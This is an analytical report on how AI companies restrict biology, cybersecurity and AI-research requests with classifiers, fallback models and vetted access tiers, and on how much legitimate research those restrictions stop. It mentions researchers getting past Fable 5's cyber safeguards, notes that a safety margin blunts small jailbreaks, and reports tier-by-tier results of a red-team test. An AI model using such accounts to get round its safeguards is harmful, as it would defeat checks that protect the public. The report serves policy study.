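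Lambert objects because he thinks science depends on independent checking. He thinks many people expect a few large companies to produce or mediate all the major discoveries of the future, because they have the best models and the most computing power. Outsiders need the strongest systems too if they are to check those companies' work on AI. He also considers researchers outside the big companies a "crucial mechanism" for keeping the technology safe, so limiting their work would make it less safe even if the limit affects few people.

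Lambert has a stake in this dispute because he builds open models and wants others to support them. He concedes that Anthropic is within its rights and says he had expected it to restrict AI research eventually, but the silent manipulation damaged his trust in the company more than an open restriction would have. He responded by arguing for American open-weight models that researchers can modify and control, and pointed to Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released the week before Fable 5, as a sign of progress. Open models can't replace access to Fable 5 for scientists who want to study that model's capabilities.

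The card says the limit should not affect "the vast majority of AI development or research". That is probably right for someone who trains a small classifier or tests a chatbot for bias. It is less reassuring for Lambert, who worked on Olmo, a family of open language models. People who build such models need pretraining pipelines and systems for training on many machines, and the card lists both as examples of what the classifier should catch. The classifier would therefore be working as intended if it blocked their work, even if they are a nonprofit and publish everything they do.

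### Lambert's proposal for academics and nonprofits

After the reversal, Lambert wrote that Anthropic should have set up a program giving outside AI researchers access without the safeguards. He saw no reason to exclude academics and nonprofit workers. The only valid argument he could see was that Anthropic wants to control frontier AI, and he treated that as a matter of verifying customers' identities, as banks do when someone opens an account.

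Anthropic had already accepted this idea in other fields. The June system card describes Mythos 5 as available to vetted partners who defend critical software and announces a trusted access program for biology. The section on the new safeguards describes no such route for AI research. A researcher whose request is flagged gets the answer from Opus, or can appeal if the classifier made a mistake. An appeal doesn't help someone whose work really is on the list.

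As of December 2026, the contracts allow for individual permission. Anthropic can expressly approve a competing use under its business terms, its usage policy allows training on outputs with prior authorization, and OpenAI makes case-by-case exceptions for particular partners. On paper, these provisions come close to Lambert's proposal, but each researcher has to ask for permission, and the companies have published no criteria for granting it. Contractual permission also doesn't turn off a classifier, so a university with Anthropic's written approval to train a model could still have its requests to Fable 5 sent to Opus.

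A program for AI research would be harder to design than one for biology. A vetted biologist can publish a vaccine study and leave out the details that would help someone make a weapon. An open-model group exists to publish its weights, code and training methods, so any help it got from Fable 5 would soon reach the developers Anthropic wants to hold back, even if Anthropic had checked the group's identity. The company could more easily admit people who evaluate models or study their inner workings, but findings about why a model reasons well can also help someone train a better one.

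## The case for blocking first and loosening later

Anthropic and OpenAI both admit that their biology safeguards hinder legitimate research. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", and Anthropic says it knew before launch that Fable 5's filters would frustrate biologists. The companies accept this because they fear that a more permissive model would help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic also presents much of the disruption as temporary, since it plans to allow more as its filters improve.

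### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

The argument starts from what the model can do. Anthropic says its tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. According to the system card, the company treats the underlying model as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It doesn't think the model can replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop new weapons, but it found this "much less clear" than for earlier models.

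The card describes a test in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defense against an engineered crop fungus. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease, but two of the three pairs without one beat all three that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI. The test is weak evidence of how much the model contributed, because there were only six pairs and all of them used it.

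In another trial, which came closer to actual misuse, five teams planned a catastrophic biological attack with the model's help. Reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic couldn't check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. It judged the catastrophic risk from new weapons to be low but very uncertain, and higher than for any previous model.

Useful and harmful requests look alike. To make a live vaccine against a pathogen, scientists have to grow that pathogen. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocked every question about growing pathogens or isolating venom toxins would block questions from both kinds of research, but one that allowed them would also let the model help a poisoner who described the work as drug research.

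Anthropic argues that sophisticated attackers know this and disguise their requests. It cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which judged that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs. In September the company said it had blocked misuse that could have supported biological weapons (Associated Press, *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). But states are an awkward example for defending filters, because Anthropic concedes in the system card that a determined state might steal the model itself, which a filter wouldn't prevent.

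Because the worst outcome would be a catastrophe, Anthropic ruled out releasing Fable 5 with biology unblocked. It could either release the model with almost all biology blocked or hold it back from everyone until the filters were more precise, which it expected to take weeks or months. Biologists would have had to use an Opus model either way, but the early release let programmers and lawyers use the better model, Fable 5.

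The wait for the first big update to the biology filter was fairly short. It came on August 7, less than two months after the release, and the government's order had taken the model offline for almost three weeks of that time. If Anthropic had held the release until the update, people in other fields would have lost about six weeks of use. Professional biologists have waited much longer. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocks fewer biology requests than the version before it but still blocks most biology research tasks.

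OpenAI had made a similar argument a year earlier in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), which predicted that the company's next models would be able to give meaningful help to novices trying to create biological threats. OpenAI thought it unacceptable "to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before choosing its safeguards. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, wanted the models to recognize dangers with "near perfection". In remarks quoted by Futurism, he said that even "one in 100,000 performance" would not be sufficient. A company that wants to catch nearly every dangerous request will usually have to block many harmless ones too.

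OpenAI and Anthropic restrict answers to dual-use questions differently. OpenAI trains its models to answer in general terms and leave out laboratory steps and troubleshooting. Separate monitors block answers that look unsafe. A virologist may therefore get a vague answer from OpenAI's best model, whereas Anthropic would give a fuller answer from a weaker model.

Some outsiders agree with blocking first and loosening later. The security researcher Matt Suiche thought it was better to "catch more people than not enough" at release and relax the limits over time, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, praised OpenAI's safeguards but said the real test would be how they perform.

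### How the safety margin works

Anthropic pictures biology requests along a line, with clearly benign ones on the left, clearly harmful ones on the right and dual-use ones in between. The classifier blocks everything to the right of a boundary on this line. If the classifier never made a mistake, Anthropic could put the boundary exactly where dual-use requests begin. Anthropic deliberately puts it further left, so the classifier also blocks a safety margin of requests that the company considers very likely benign.

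The margin allows for the classifier's errors. A dangerous request that looks somewhat more innocent than it is will probably still be blocked. The margin also makes small jailbreaks less useful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which deals with the cybersecurity filters, explains that a user who gets slightly past the boundary usually reaches only material inside the margin, which is unlikely to do harm.

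Fable 5 launched with restrictions broad enough to affect some very basic questions. The day after its release, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and was passed to a weaker model, according to *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 was answering the question normally.

A company can loosen such a filter by moving the boundary to the right without changing the classifier, but this lets through more dangerous requests along with some harmless ones. It is better to improve the classifier first, so that it mistakes fewer harmless requests for dangerous ones and needs a smaller margin. Anthropic says it did this for the August update. Its staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed from restricted content, and described benign uses in detail.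 They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments on the changes. They then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

Anthropic published how much blocked requests fell but not how many dangerous requests each version of the classifier missed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from a more tolerant boundary.

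Safeguards can also become stricter again. In June, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped their technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

A smaller margin does little for virologists and toxicologists, whose requests Anthropic intends to block. The Next Web, in *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, described the company as "moving the fence, not taking it down". Better filters should solve most of the problem for students and doctors, but professional researchers need Anthropic either to change its mind about what is dangerous or to give them separate access.

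### The argument as a rule

Neither company has published a formula, but their reasoning compares the harm that a block prevents with the benefit that it destroys. On that reasoning, a provider should block a request when

**p · q · H > (1 − p) · s · B**

Nobody knows the real values, so the numbers here are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the request is malicious | 1 in 100,000 |
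| q | Share of the harm that a block prevents | 0.5 or 0.02 |
| H | Average harm from answering a malicious request | 10 million |
| s | Share of the value that a legitimate user loses to a block | 0.6 |
| B | Benefit of answering a legitimate request | 10 |

H and B must be in the same unit, such as dollars. The value of s is below 1 because a blocked user still gets an answer from the weaker model. The value of q is below 1 because an attacker may reword the request, use another company's model or find the information in a library.

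Suppose a block prevents half the harm, so q is 0.5. The left side is 0.00001 × 0.5 × 10,000,000, or 50. The right side is 0.99999 × 0.6 × 10, or about 6. The left side is larger, so the provider should block the request, even though 99,999 of every 100,000 people who send one like it mean no harm.

Suppose that attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere, so a block prevents only 2% of the harm. The left side falls to 2 and the right side stays at about 6, so the provider should answer. With these numbers, the decision changes when q is about 0.06. Only evidence about real blocks can show whether they prevent more or less than that.

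Anthropic reasons similarly about software flaws. In its account of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, the company says it wants to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find. If many models can find a flaw, Anthropic considers it beneficial to let Fable 5 find and fix it too, because blocking the search would deny attackers very little. It still blocks many of these easier searches as part of the safety margin.

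The rule also helps explain why a provider might start with a broad block and narrow it later. A classifier that can't distinguish a pupil's homework from a weapon maker's question has to treat them as one group, with one value of p. If 10 of the group's million requests are malicious, the rate is 1 in 100,000, as in the example, and with q at 0.5 the provider blocks all million requests.

A better classifier might pick out 800,000 everyday questions with a malicious rate of only 1 in 8 million. For those questions the left side of the formula drops to about 0.6, well below 6, so the provider should allow them. Nearly all the malicious requests are now among the other 200,000, where the rate is about 1 in 20,000 and the left side rises to about 250. The better classifier therefore lets the pupil's questions through but strengthens the case for blocking the virologist's, which remain in the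 riskier group. Under this rule, professional biologists could keep complaining until the provider can tell them apart from attackers.

### The harm is a guess

The rule's most obvious weakness is H. A value of 10 million dollars could come from assuming that a pandemic would cost 10 trillion dollars and that answering a malicious request has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to one. Someone else might put the chance at 1 in 100 million. H is then 100,000 dollars, the left side is 0.5 even if a block prevents half the harm, and the provider should answer. We can't determine by experiment which guess is closer. If a company makes H large enough, it can justify blocking almost anything, even a basic question such as what protein is.

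OpenAI concedes that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. He thinks this mostly leads to good decisions, and he agreed that the new model hadn't reached the next biology threshold, but he wants Anthropic to explain what result would have counted as reaching it. Blocked researchers could reasonably ask what result would end their restrictions.

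OpenAI replies that the stakes justify acting before the evidence is complete. Sella Nevo, who directs the Center on AI, Security, and Technology at the research organization RAND, makes a similar point in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. He says nobody knows how fast these abilities will advance or who will try to misuse them first, but the time to build preventive measures is now. Blocking first also leaves room to correct a mistake, because Anthropic can later lift a block that turns out to be unnecessary, while an epidemic can't be undone.

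These are good reasons to act on an uncertain estimate, but a provider still has to choose which estimate to use. Under the rule, with q at 0.5 and the other numbers as above, blocking is right whenever H is more than about 1.2 million. For the imagined pandemic, that is a chance of about 1 in 8 million that an answered malicious request leads to it. People who disagree about the exact danger may still agree on whether it is above or below that level. Even a high estimate doesn't always justify blocking, since the example with q at 0.02 favored answering with an H of 10 million.

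### Cures that come later

The value of 10 for B might be about right for someone who wants a lab result explained, but it leaves out patients who would benefit from a drug a researcher developed with the model's help. TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs* reports that Divergence Labs used Claude to generate about 35,000 molecular designs in a month for a possible food-allergy treatment. In early experiments, three of the designs seemed better than the standard medication at clearing cells of an immune molecule involved in allergies. These are company results, and most of the treatments described in the article are still experimental.

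A small chance of a cure can change the result as much as a small chance of a catastrophe. Suppose one legitimate request in 10 million leads to a treatment worth $10 billion that wouldn't otherwise exist. That adds 1,000 to B, so the right side of the formula rises from about 6 to about 606. Even if a block prevents half the harm, the left side is only 50, and the provider should answer. Counting unlikely disasters but not unlikely cures biases the calculation toward blocking.

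Defenders of blocking can answer that it would delay most treatments rather than prevent them. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic says that much of the difficulty in speeding up drug development comes more from policy and operations than from scientific ability. It got the results in that post with a combination of Mythos and Opus models, so researchers who have only Opus may still get some of the benefit. A few weeks' delay in the design stage may also matter little if the drug then spends years in trials.

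This answer is convincing for a short block but less so for a long one. Even if a treatment eventually arrives, some patients will die or suffer during the delay, and for them the loss is as irreversible as the harm from an attack. Some of the blocked work may also reduce H, since a vaccine or a better test would limit the damage from an epidemic, whether natural or started by an attacker. OpenAI made this point in its 2026 biodefense plan, which says the best way to strengthen biological security is to give responsible defenders advanced abilities while developing safeguards.

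The formula is least helpful for the requests that matter most. Homework questions have a low B and a low H, so a mistake in either direction has minor consequences. Questions about how a toxin binds to its target or how a virus evades immunity can have both a high B and a high H, and a small change in either guess can reverse the answer.

### Losses the provider doesn't bear

The provider decides what to block, but laboratories and patients suffer most of the harm that blocking causes. Anthropic would face lawsuits, regulation and public anger if an attacker used Fable 5 to make a weapon, but if a model's refusal delayed a vaccine by a year, probably nobody would trace the delay to the company. A provider that looks after its own interests could therefore block too much while sincerely believing that it has weighed both sides.

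For example, with the earlier numbers, when q is 0.02, a block prevents harm worth 2 but causes legitimate users a loss of about 6, so the provider should answer. If the provider feels only a tenth of the users' loss, it weighs 0.6 against 2 and blocks the request.

One reply is that customers can leave. Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to want biologists as customers, and it loosened the filters after people complained. Lambert accepted that a new classifier would have extra false positives and regarded the trade-off between users' satisfaction and revenue as Anthropic's business. But he also saw it as a sign of concentrated power that a company can treat its users this way and still lead the market. If researchers have no equally good model to switch to, the threat of leaving does little to protect them.

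A better reply is that the provider doesn't bear most of the harm from an attack either. A pandemic could cost the world trillions of dollars, far more than any AI company could pay in damages. A purely selfish company might therefore give too little weight to both sides of the formula, and it isn't obvious which error would be larger. If such a company were losing customers to a more permissive rival, it could block too little.

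The objection is therefore a reason to distrust the company's calculation, but not proof that the company blocks too much. To check that, an outsider would need to see the estimates behind the decision, including how many legitimate requests the filter stops and how many dangerous ones it misses. Delaying the release would have given Anthropic a stronger incentive to improve its filters quickly, because it would have lost revenue from every customer in the meantime. Instead, it blocked biology and sold access for everything else, so it kept most of its revenue while biologists waited.

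## Vetted access: how the companies handle research requests now

A provider can also decide whether to answer based on who is asking. Trusted access programs let it answer a vaccine laboratory's question about viral immunity while still blocking the same question from everyone else. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced two models in September 2026, explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only people and organizations in Anthropic's trusted access programs can use Mythos.

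### The argument for judging the person

Vetting could change whether a provider should block a request under the formula. In the invented example, 1 in 20,000 of the riskier biology requests was malicious, and a block prevented harm worth about 250 while causing legitimate users a loss of about 6. Suppose vetting lowers the malicious rate to 1 in 10 million. A block then prevents harm worth only 0.5 and still causes a loss of about 6, so the provider should answer. A better classifier couldn't make this difference for a virologist who asks the same questions as an attacker.

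Vetting also makes users accountable. A scientist who signs an agreement under their own name could damage their career by breaking it, and the company knows whom to contact when something looks wrong. Other fields already work like this. A pharmacist dispenses morphine on a doctor's prescription, whatever the patient's explanation, and American laboratories that keep the most dangerous pathogens must register with the federal government.

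Under these precedents, someone with a good question but no license gets no access. A company that looked only at the person would allow too much, since even a vetted virologist doesn't need help making a virus spread faster. In practice, Anthropic and OpenAI judge both the person and the request. They check the applicant, permit a list of activities, and still block the worst requests from everyone.

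### Credits and discounts for scientists

Some programs for scientists only make the models cheaper. They are easy to confuse with trusted access because they also require an application and check the applicant's affiliation.

Anthropic's AI for Science program gives researchers free API credits. On a help page from March, Anthropic (2026) tells applicants that the program does not exempt them from its usage policy or give them access to non-public models. Its staff will act against an account whose requests reach "violation rate thresholds", whoever is paying for them. Anthropic also refuses an exemption to researchers who want to jailbreak the models without having their account flagged. It calls their work crucial to AI safety but says that it has to keep a free, high-volume program sustainable.

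In August, Anthropic opened 10,000 seats for scientists for one year and raised the maximum credit per project from $20,000 to $50,000. To get the seats, a principal investigator (the scientist who leads a research group) has to verify their position at an academic or nonprofit institution, and can then add the rest of the lab. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* lists standard seats as free (they normally cost $20 a month) and premium seats at $15.

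The credit program has focused on biology, but biologists can't spend the credits on Anthropic's best model for biology. The August announcement limited researchers in biology and chemistry to Opus models for now. Anthropic reported scores of 52.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.0% for Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks. The gap may be different for laboratory biology, and Anthropic has since released a stronger Opus model. But a biologist with a $50,000 grant may still be using a noticeably weaker model than a physicist with the same grant.

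Applicants for credits also go through a biosecurity assessment, even though the program doesn't lift any safeguards. Under the program's official rules, Anthropic's selection decisions are final and binding. According to the March help page, the company can't reply individually to unsuccessful applicants because there are so many. A rejected biologist may therefore never learn whether the reason was the quality of the science or the risk of misuse.

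### The trusted access programs

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which is for security specialists, has the most detailed published rules. It used to offer a single level of access to some Opus and Sonnet models. In October the company divided it into three tiers and merged it with Project Glasswing, under which selected organizations had been using Mythos models to search their own systems for flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reported that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The figure comes from Anthropic, which thinks it is an undercount.

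The rules for the three tiers come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as of the beginning of December. The table lists them alongside the companies' biology programs.

| Program | Who may apply | What the company checks | What it permits | What stays blocked or forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations, and individuals on a paid plan | Identity, the applicant's security work, and an organization's login security | Incident response, malware analysis, validating vulnerabilities | Offensive work reserved for the higher tiers |
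| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Also the team's record, background checks and control of devices | Authorized penetration testing, simulated attacks, writing exploits | Deploying ransomware, testing high-risk safety systems |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Also authority to test critical systems; the US government takes part in the review | Testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks | Mass destruction of data, physical damage, extortion |
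| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life sciences professionals | Conditions developed with the US government | Professional research and development with Mythos 5.1 | Everything covered by safeguards in other fields |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organizations | Identity, authority to apply, research purpose | Uses described in the approved application, such as vaccine development | Any use outside the approved application |
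| OpenAI, Life Science Research Special Access | Selected institutions with a service agreement | Biosafety, security and intended use | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects | Weaponization and other acute risks |

Anthropic bans mass destruction of data, physical damage, extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference in all three of its cyber tiers, and its ordinary usage policy also applies in each. The program loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a vetted penetration tester who asks about a toxin gets the same treatment as anyone else.

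Members must let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse, though organizations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos may keep that exemption. Members may use the access only on their own organization's systems, or for independent bug bounty work and vulnerability reports. They need separate approval to work for clients, and Anthropic can expel members who do so without it. The company may also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

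A team can also lose its access for more mundane reasons. In the two higher tiers, every administrator of an organization's API account counts toward the limit on how many people may have access. If the organization exceeds that limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until it removes someone.

Anthropic has published less about its biology program. In September it said it had enrolled the first participants with the US government and would soon open the program to more scientists. At the time, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations. Biologists have a strong reason to want access because, in the company's own tests, nearly half of the proteins the model designed bound to their targets, compared with a typical 10% to 15% in the field. Two outside organizations checked the designs in the laboratory.

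OpenAI has several levels of access. Institutions that already have a service agreement can apply to its older special access program through their account representative. In June, OpenAI said that under this program the model may give fuller answers on dual-use subjects. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an application form for organizations that want to use its mainline models. It directs those that need the company's "most bio-capable models" to a separate program for GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI also runs Trusted Access for Cyber, a program for security work.

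The terms attached to the biology form require an organization to have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who oversees the access. The organization must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, unauthorized access or a breach of the terms. False information on the form counts as a serious breach of both the special terms and the organization's main contract. OpenAI can suspend or end the access without a refund, and can change the terms by posting a new version on the website. An organization accepts the new terms if it keeps using the program.

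### How much approval changes

Anthropic tested how its access tiers affect Claude Opus 5.5 on ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation, running each challenge five times. According to Help Net Security, the safeguards for ordinary users blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, 46 attempts were blocked at some point and four succeeded. With Red Team Access, no attempts were blocked and the model completed 34.

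Red Team Access removes the obstacle to offensive work, while Defense Access mostly leaves it in place. This is roughly what Anthropic intended, because the test's challenges imitate attacks. The test doesn't measure how often the model will interrupt a hospital's security team while they analyze malware, which is what Defense Access is for.

Anthropic warns approved members that they may still meet refusals and blocks on permitted work while it refines the safeguards. In an email of September 2, before the new tiers were introduced, its Safeguards Team told an applicant to check first that they were using the approved account (Fintable, 2026, hosts a copy). If they were, and the work was within the approval, they could fill in a form and the team would review the specific block. This is a better remedy than the feedback button ordinary users get, because someone at the company looks at the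 case. The team also wrote that ransomware development stays blocked whatever the user's status.

Approval can come quickly. In the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), a security researcher described being blocked one morning and approved about three hours later. The researcher thought both decisions were right and guessed that Anthropic looks for public work tied to a specific organization, such as published vulnerability reports, conference talks or a security firm with customers. That guess is based on one successful application, but Anthropic's current advice is similar. The company asks for evidence it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

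### Three applicants

A principal investigator who develops vaccines at an American university can get free seats for her laboratory and apply for credits, but her professional questions will go to Opus. To get fuller answers from Mythos, she needs to join the Life Sciences Verification Program. The program is meant for people in her country and profession, but she has to wait until Anthropic opens enrollment to her.

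A university biologist can't sign up for vetted access at OpenAI alone. Whoever submits the form must have authority to bind the university, so she will probably need its contracts office to submit it. The office will ask who will monitor her laboratory for insider threats and who can report a problem within 24 hours. A large university may already have such people for its work with dangerous pathogens. A small college probably doesn't, even if its biologist is just as trustworthy.

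Her application also limits what the laboratory may do later. OpenAI approves the uses that the application describes, and the university must report any material change. If a doctoral student notices something unexpected and wants to start a side project on another virus, the laboratory may need to update the application first. A broad description would avoid some of these delays, but OpenAI may be less willing to approve it.

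The second applicant is an independent security researcher in Kenya who earns rewards by reporting flaws to companies. Anthropic's cyber program explicitly accepts people like him, though only for Defense Access. He needs a paid plan, a passport or other original photo ID, and a phone that can take a live selfie. He also has to describe his work, and a public profile on a bug bounty site would help. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, and if it turns him down, he can apply again after seven days.

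His approval includes Mythos models, though on the cheapest paid plan he must buy usage credits to run them. If he uses the API, he also has to replace his access keys every week, and from December 15 he can't use these keys at all. Anthropic recommends a system that issues short-lived credentials instead, which is sensible security but will be easier for a company with an IT department to set up than for him.

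His larger problem is that Defense Access lets him validate a vulnerability, but Anthropic lists exploit development under Red Team Access. The model may help him confirm a flaw but stop before he has the working exploit he needs to convince a company.

A better record wouldn't get him Red Team Access, because individuals aren't eligible. Starting a firm wouldn't help soon either, because a small testing firm without one of the recognized credentials must have been registered for at least a year. It must also employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates and provide a client reference or similar proof of recent work. These rules make it harder to pose as a tester, but they also exclude a skilled person who works alone. He can still use the general models to look for flaws, which Anthropic began allowing on Fable 5.1 in September, and write the exploit himself.

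The third applicant is a graduate student who studies extremist recruitment. She wants a model to label several thousand posts and then write artificial ones to train a detector. None of the programs in the table covers her subject. She may not need special access for the labeling, because models will usually classify hateful text. She needs an exception for the artificial posts, but neither Google's policy nor OpenAI's describes how a student can request one.

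Her supervisor could add her to the laboratory's free plan, and she could apply for credits. Extremism research isn't among the fields Anthropic names for the credits, though the list also includes any other field that could have significant scientific impact. Neither the plan nor the credits would change what the model refuses, and they might create a risk for her colleagues. Anthropic advises research groups to share one account and measures violations by organization, so if its systems misclassified her posts as promoting extremism, her requests could count against everyone in the group.

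The gap may have a technical cause. The biology and cybersecurity blocks come mainly from classifiers, which a company can switch off for one account. A refusal to write recruitment posts probably comes from the model's training, so the company would have to give her a differently trained model. Companies also have more to gain from serving drug makers and banks than from serving scholars of extremism. For now, she will probably use a commercial model for the labels and an open-weight model for the artificial posts.

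### The company as judge and competitor

Critics of company-run testing programs objected in 2024 that companies choose their own examiners. Trusted access raises a similar problem for researchers who aren't examining the company, because the company may want to do the same research itself.

Anthropic has its own biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a report from Reuters. The company has said it will run early-stage drug programs, and it reportedly paid about $400 million in stock for the startup Coefficient Bio. So Anthropic decides which outside biologists may use Mythos while doing its own biological research. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery.

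Nothing in these reports suggests that Anthropic has turned down a scientist to protect its own projects. It also has a commercial reason to admit biologists, who would pay for the model. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of life sciences, said the company would work on diseases that traditional drug companies don't find financially attractive. That makes a conflict with a large drug maker less likely, but academics and charities often work on those diseases too. The US government's part in the biology program might restrain Anthropic if it wanted to favor its own work, but the government is there to prevent weapons and may take little interest in whether Anthropic treats its competitors fairly.

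Published criteria help more, because an in-house security team that wants Red Team Access can look up which certificates and reports Anthropic accepts, and can apply again with better evidence. Biologists had no comparable list when Anthropic announced their program in September. Even in the cyber program, Anthropic both writes the criteria and decides who meets them, and an applicant who disputes a decision can only ask Anthropic again.

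### Exclusion by country and institution

In October, the help page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed several reasons an organization might not get access. One is that Anthropic cannot confirm who the applicant is. Anthropic also considers where the applicant works, including the local legal environment and the risk that someone will divert the capabilities to another use or compel the organization to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

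The worry about compulsion is reasonable, since even an honest laboratory can't keep a promise to Anthropic if its government orders otherwise. But the laboratory can't remove that risk through good conduct, so a researcher may meet every condition within their control and still be refused. Anthropic doesn't name the countries it has in mind, so the applicant in Kenya can't tell beforehand whether his address will count against him.

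The effect in biology could be worse. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for US organizations only, a laboratory in Boston might have qualified to study Lassa fever with it, but the Nigerian laboratory already working on a vaccine couldn't. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit international partners "as quickly as possible". The company had good reason to move carefully after the government's June order against access by foreign nationals, but foreign scientists still depend on the approval of a government that doesn't answer to them.

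OpenAI's biology form excludes anyone without an organization. The company could argue that an institution has biosafety staff, can supervise its scientists and will still be there if something goes wrong. An independent biologist with access to dangerous materials and no supervisor is more worrying. But the rule also excludes someone who only analyzes published data at home. Anthropic offers a lower tier to individuals in security, and a company could do the same for such people in biology, allowing data analysis but not laboratory protocols.

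### Who pays when something goes wrong

OpenAI's biology terms include an indemnity clause. If someone uses a customer organization's special credentials in a way that breaks the terms, and a third party then makes a claim against OpenAI, the organization must pay the damages and OpenAI's reasonable legal fees.

University lawyers might worry about two parts of this clause. It covers "any use" of the credentials that breaks the terms, which could include use by a thief as well as by the university's staff. It also applies "notwithstanding anything to the contrary" in the main contract, so it may override the limits on liability that OpenAI's business customers normally rely on. Someone harmed by a biological accident could claim far more than a laboratory's budget.

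OpenAI's position is easier to defend because the university can help prevent misuse. It chooses who gets the credentials and can see what they do in the laboratory. It owes nothing under the clause if everyone keeps to the terms. Without some liability, an institution might sign the form and then do little to supervise the researchers.

The clause exempts government bodies that cannot legally agree to it. This may help some public universities in the United States, because state law often limits their power to make such promises. A private university with an identical laboratory would have to accept the risk, buy insurance if it could, or go without access. OpenAI could reduce the problem by capping the amount owed, or by excusing an organization that protected its credentials properly and reported a theft within the required 24 hours.

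### Confidential research

Data retention is a burden even for applicants who qualify easily. A security researcher may have found a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and anyone who stole a record of the conversation could learn how to exploit it. Anthropic needs records to detect approved users who turn out to be attackers, and by default the program requires that people be able to review what the automated systems flag.

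Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. The customer's staff would normally do any human review. Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn of 2026. At the start of December it was not yet generally available. It is meant for organizations, so it is unlikely to help the researcher in Kenya. He will have to decide whether to trust Anthropic with a flaw before he has told the company whose software contains it.

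## How much legitimate research do the safeguards stop?

Published figures suggest that the safeguards affect a small share of all use of commercial models but most of the professional work in a few fields. Nobody outside the companies can combine these figures into a single estimate of the research lost, because some count interrupted sessions, others blocked requests, and others answers that a model declined to give.

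A false positive is a request blocked by mistake, so research blocked by a deliberate restriction on a field such as virology does not count as one. A provider could therefore bring its false positives close to zero and still stop a great deal of research.

### What Anthropic has reported about Fable

In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. We can't work out from this what share of requests they stopped, because a session may be one question or several hundred steps by an agent. Suppose people hold 100 sessions of 20 requests each, and the safeguards trigger in five of them. The safeguards would have stopped 0.25% of all requests if they stopped one request in each of those five sessions, and 5% if they stopped every request in them.

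The figure also includes blocks that worked as intended. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief took it for "a roughly 5% false-positive rate" and said that the guardrails had stopped legitimate prompts much more often in their team's tests. Routine terms such as CVEs, the catalog entries for known software flaws, often triggered them. Both reports can be accurate because Anthropic averaged over all its users, including people who never mention security, while the practitioner's team tested security prompts.

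The 5% figure probably excludes the limit on frontier AI development, because at launch that limit weakened Fable 5's answers instead of causing a fallback.

When Anthropic announced its August update, it said that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its testing. In September, it said of the same improvement that the safeguards fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The September wording is more informative because it makes clear who benefited.

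Suppose, as an invented example, that the launch version caused 1,000 biology fallbacks a day, 900 on everyday questions and 100 on professional research. An 85% drop would leave 150. If the classifier still stopped all 100 professional requests, everyday fallbacks would drop from 900 to 50, and the researchers would notice no change. Anthropic intended roughly this outcome.

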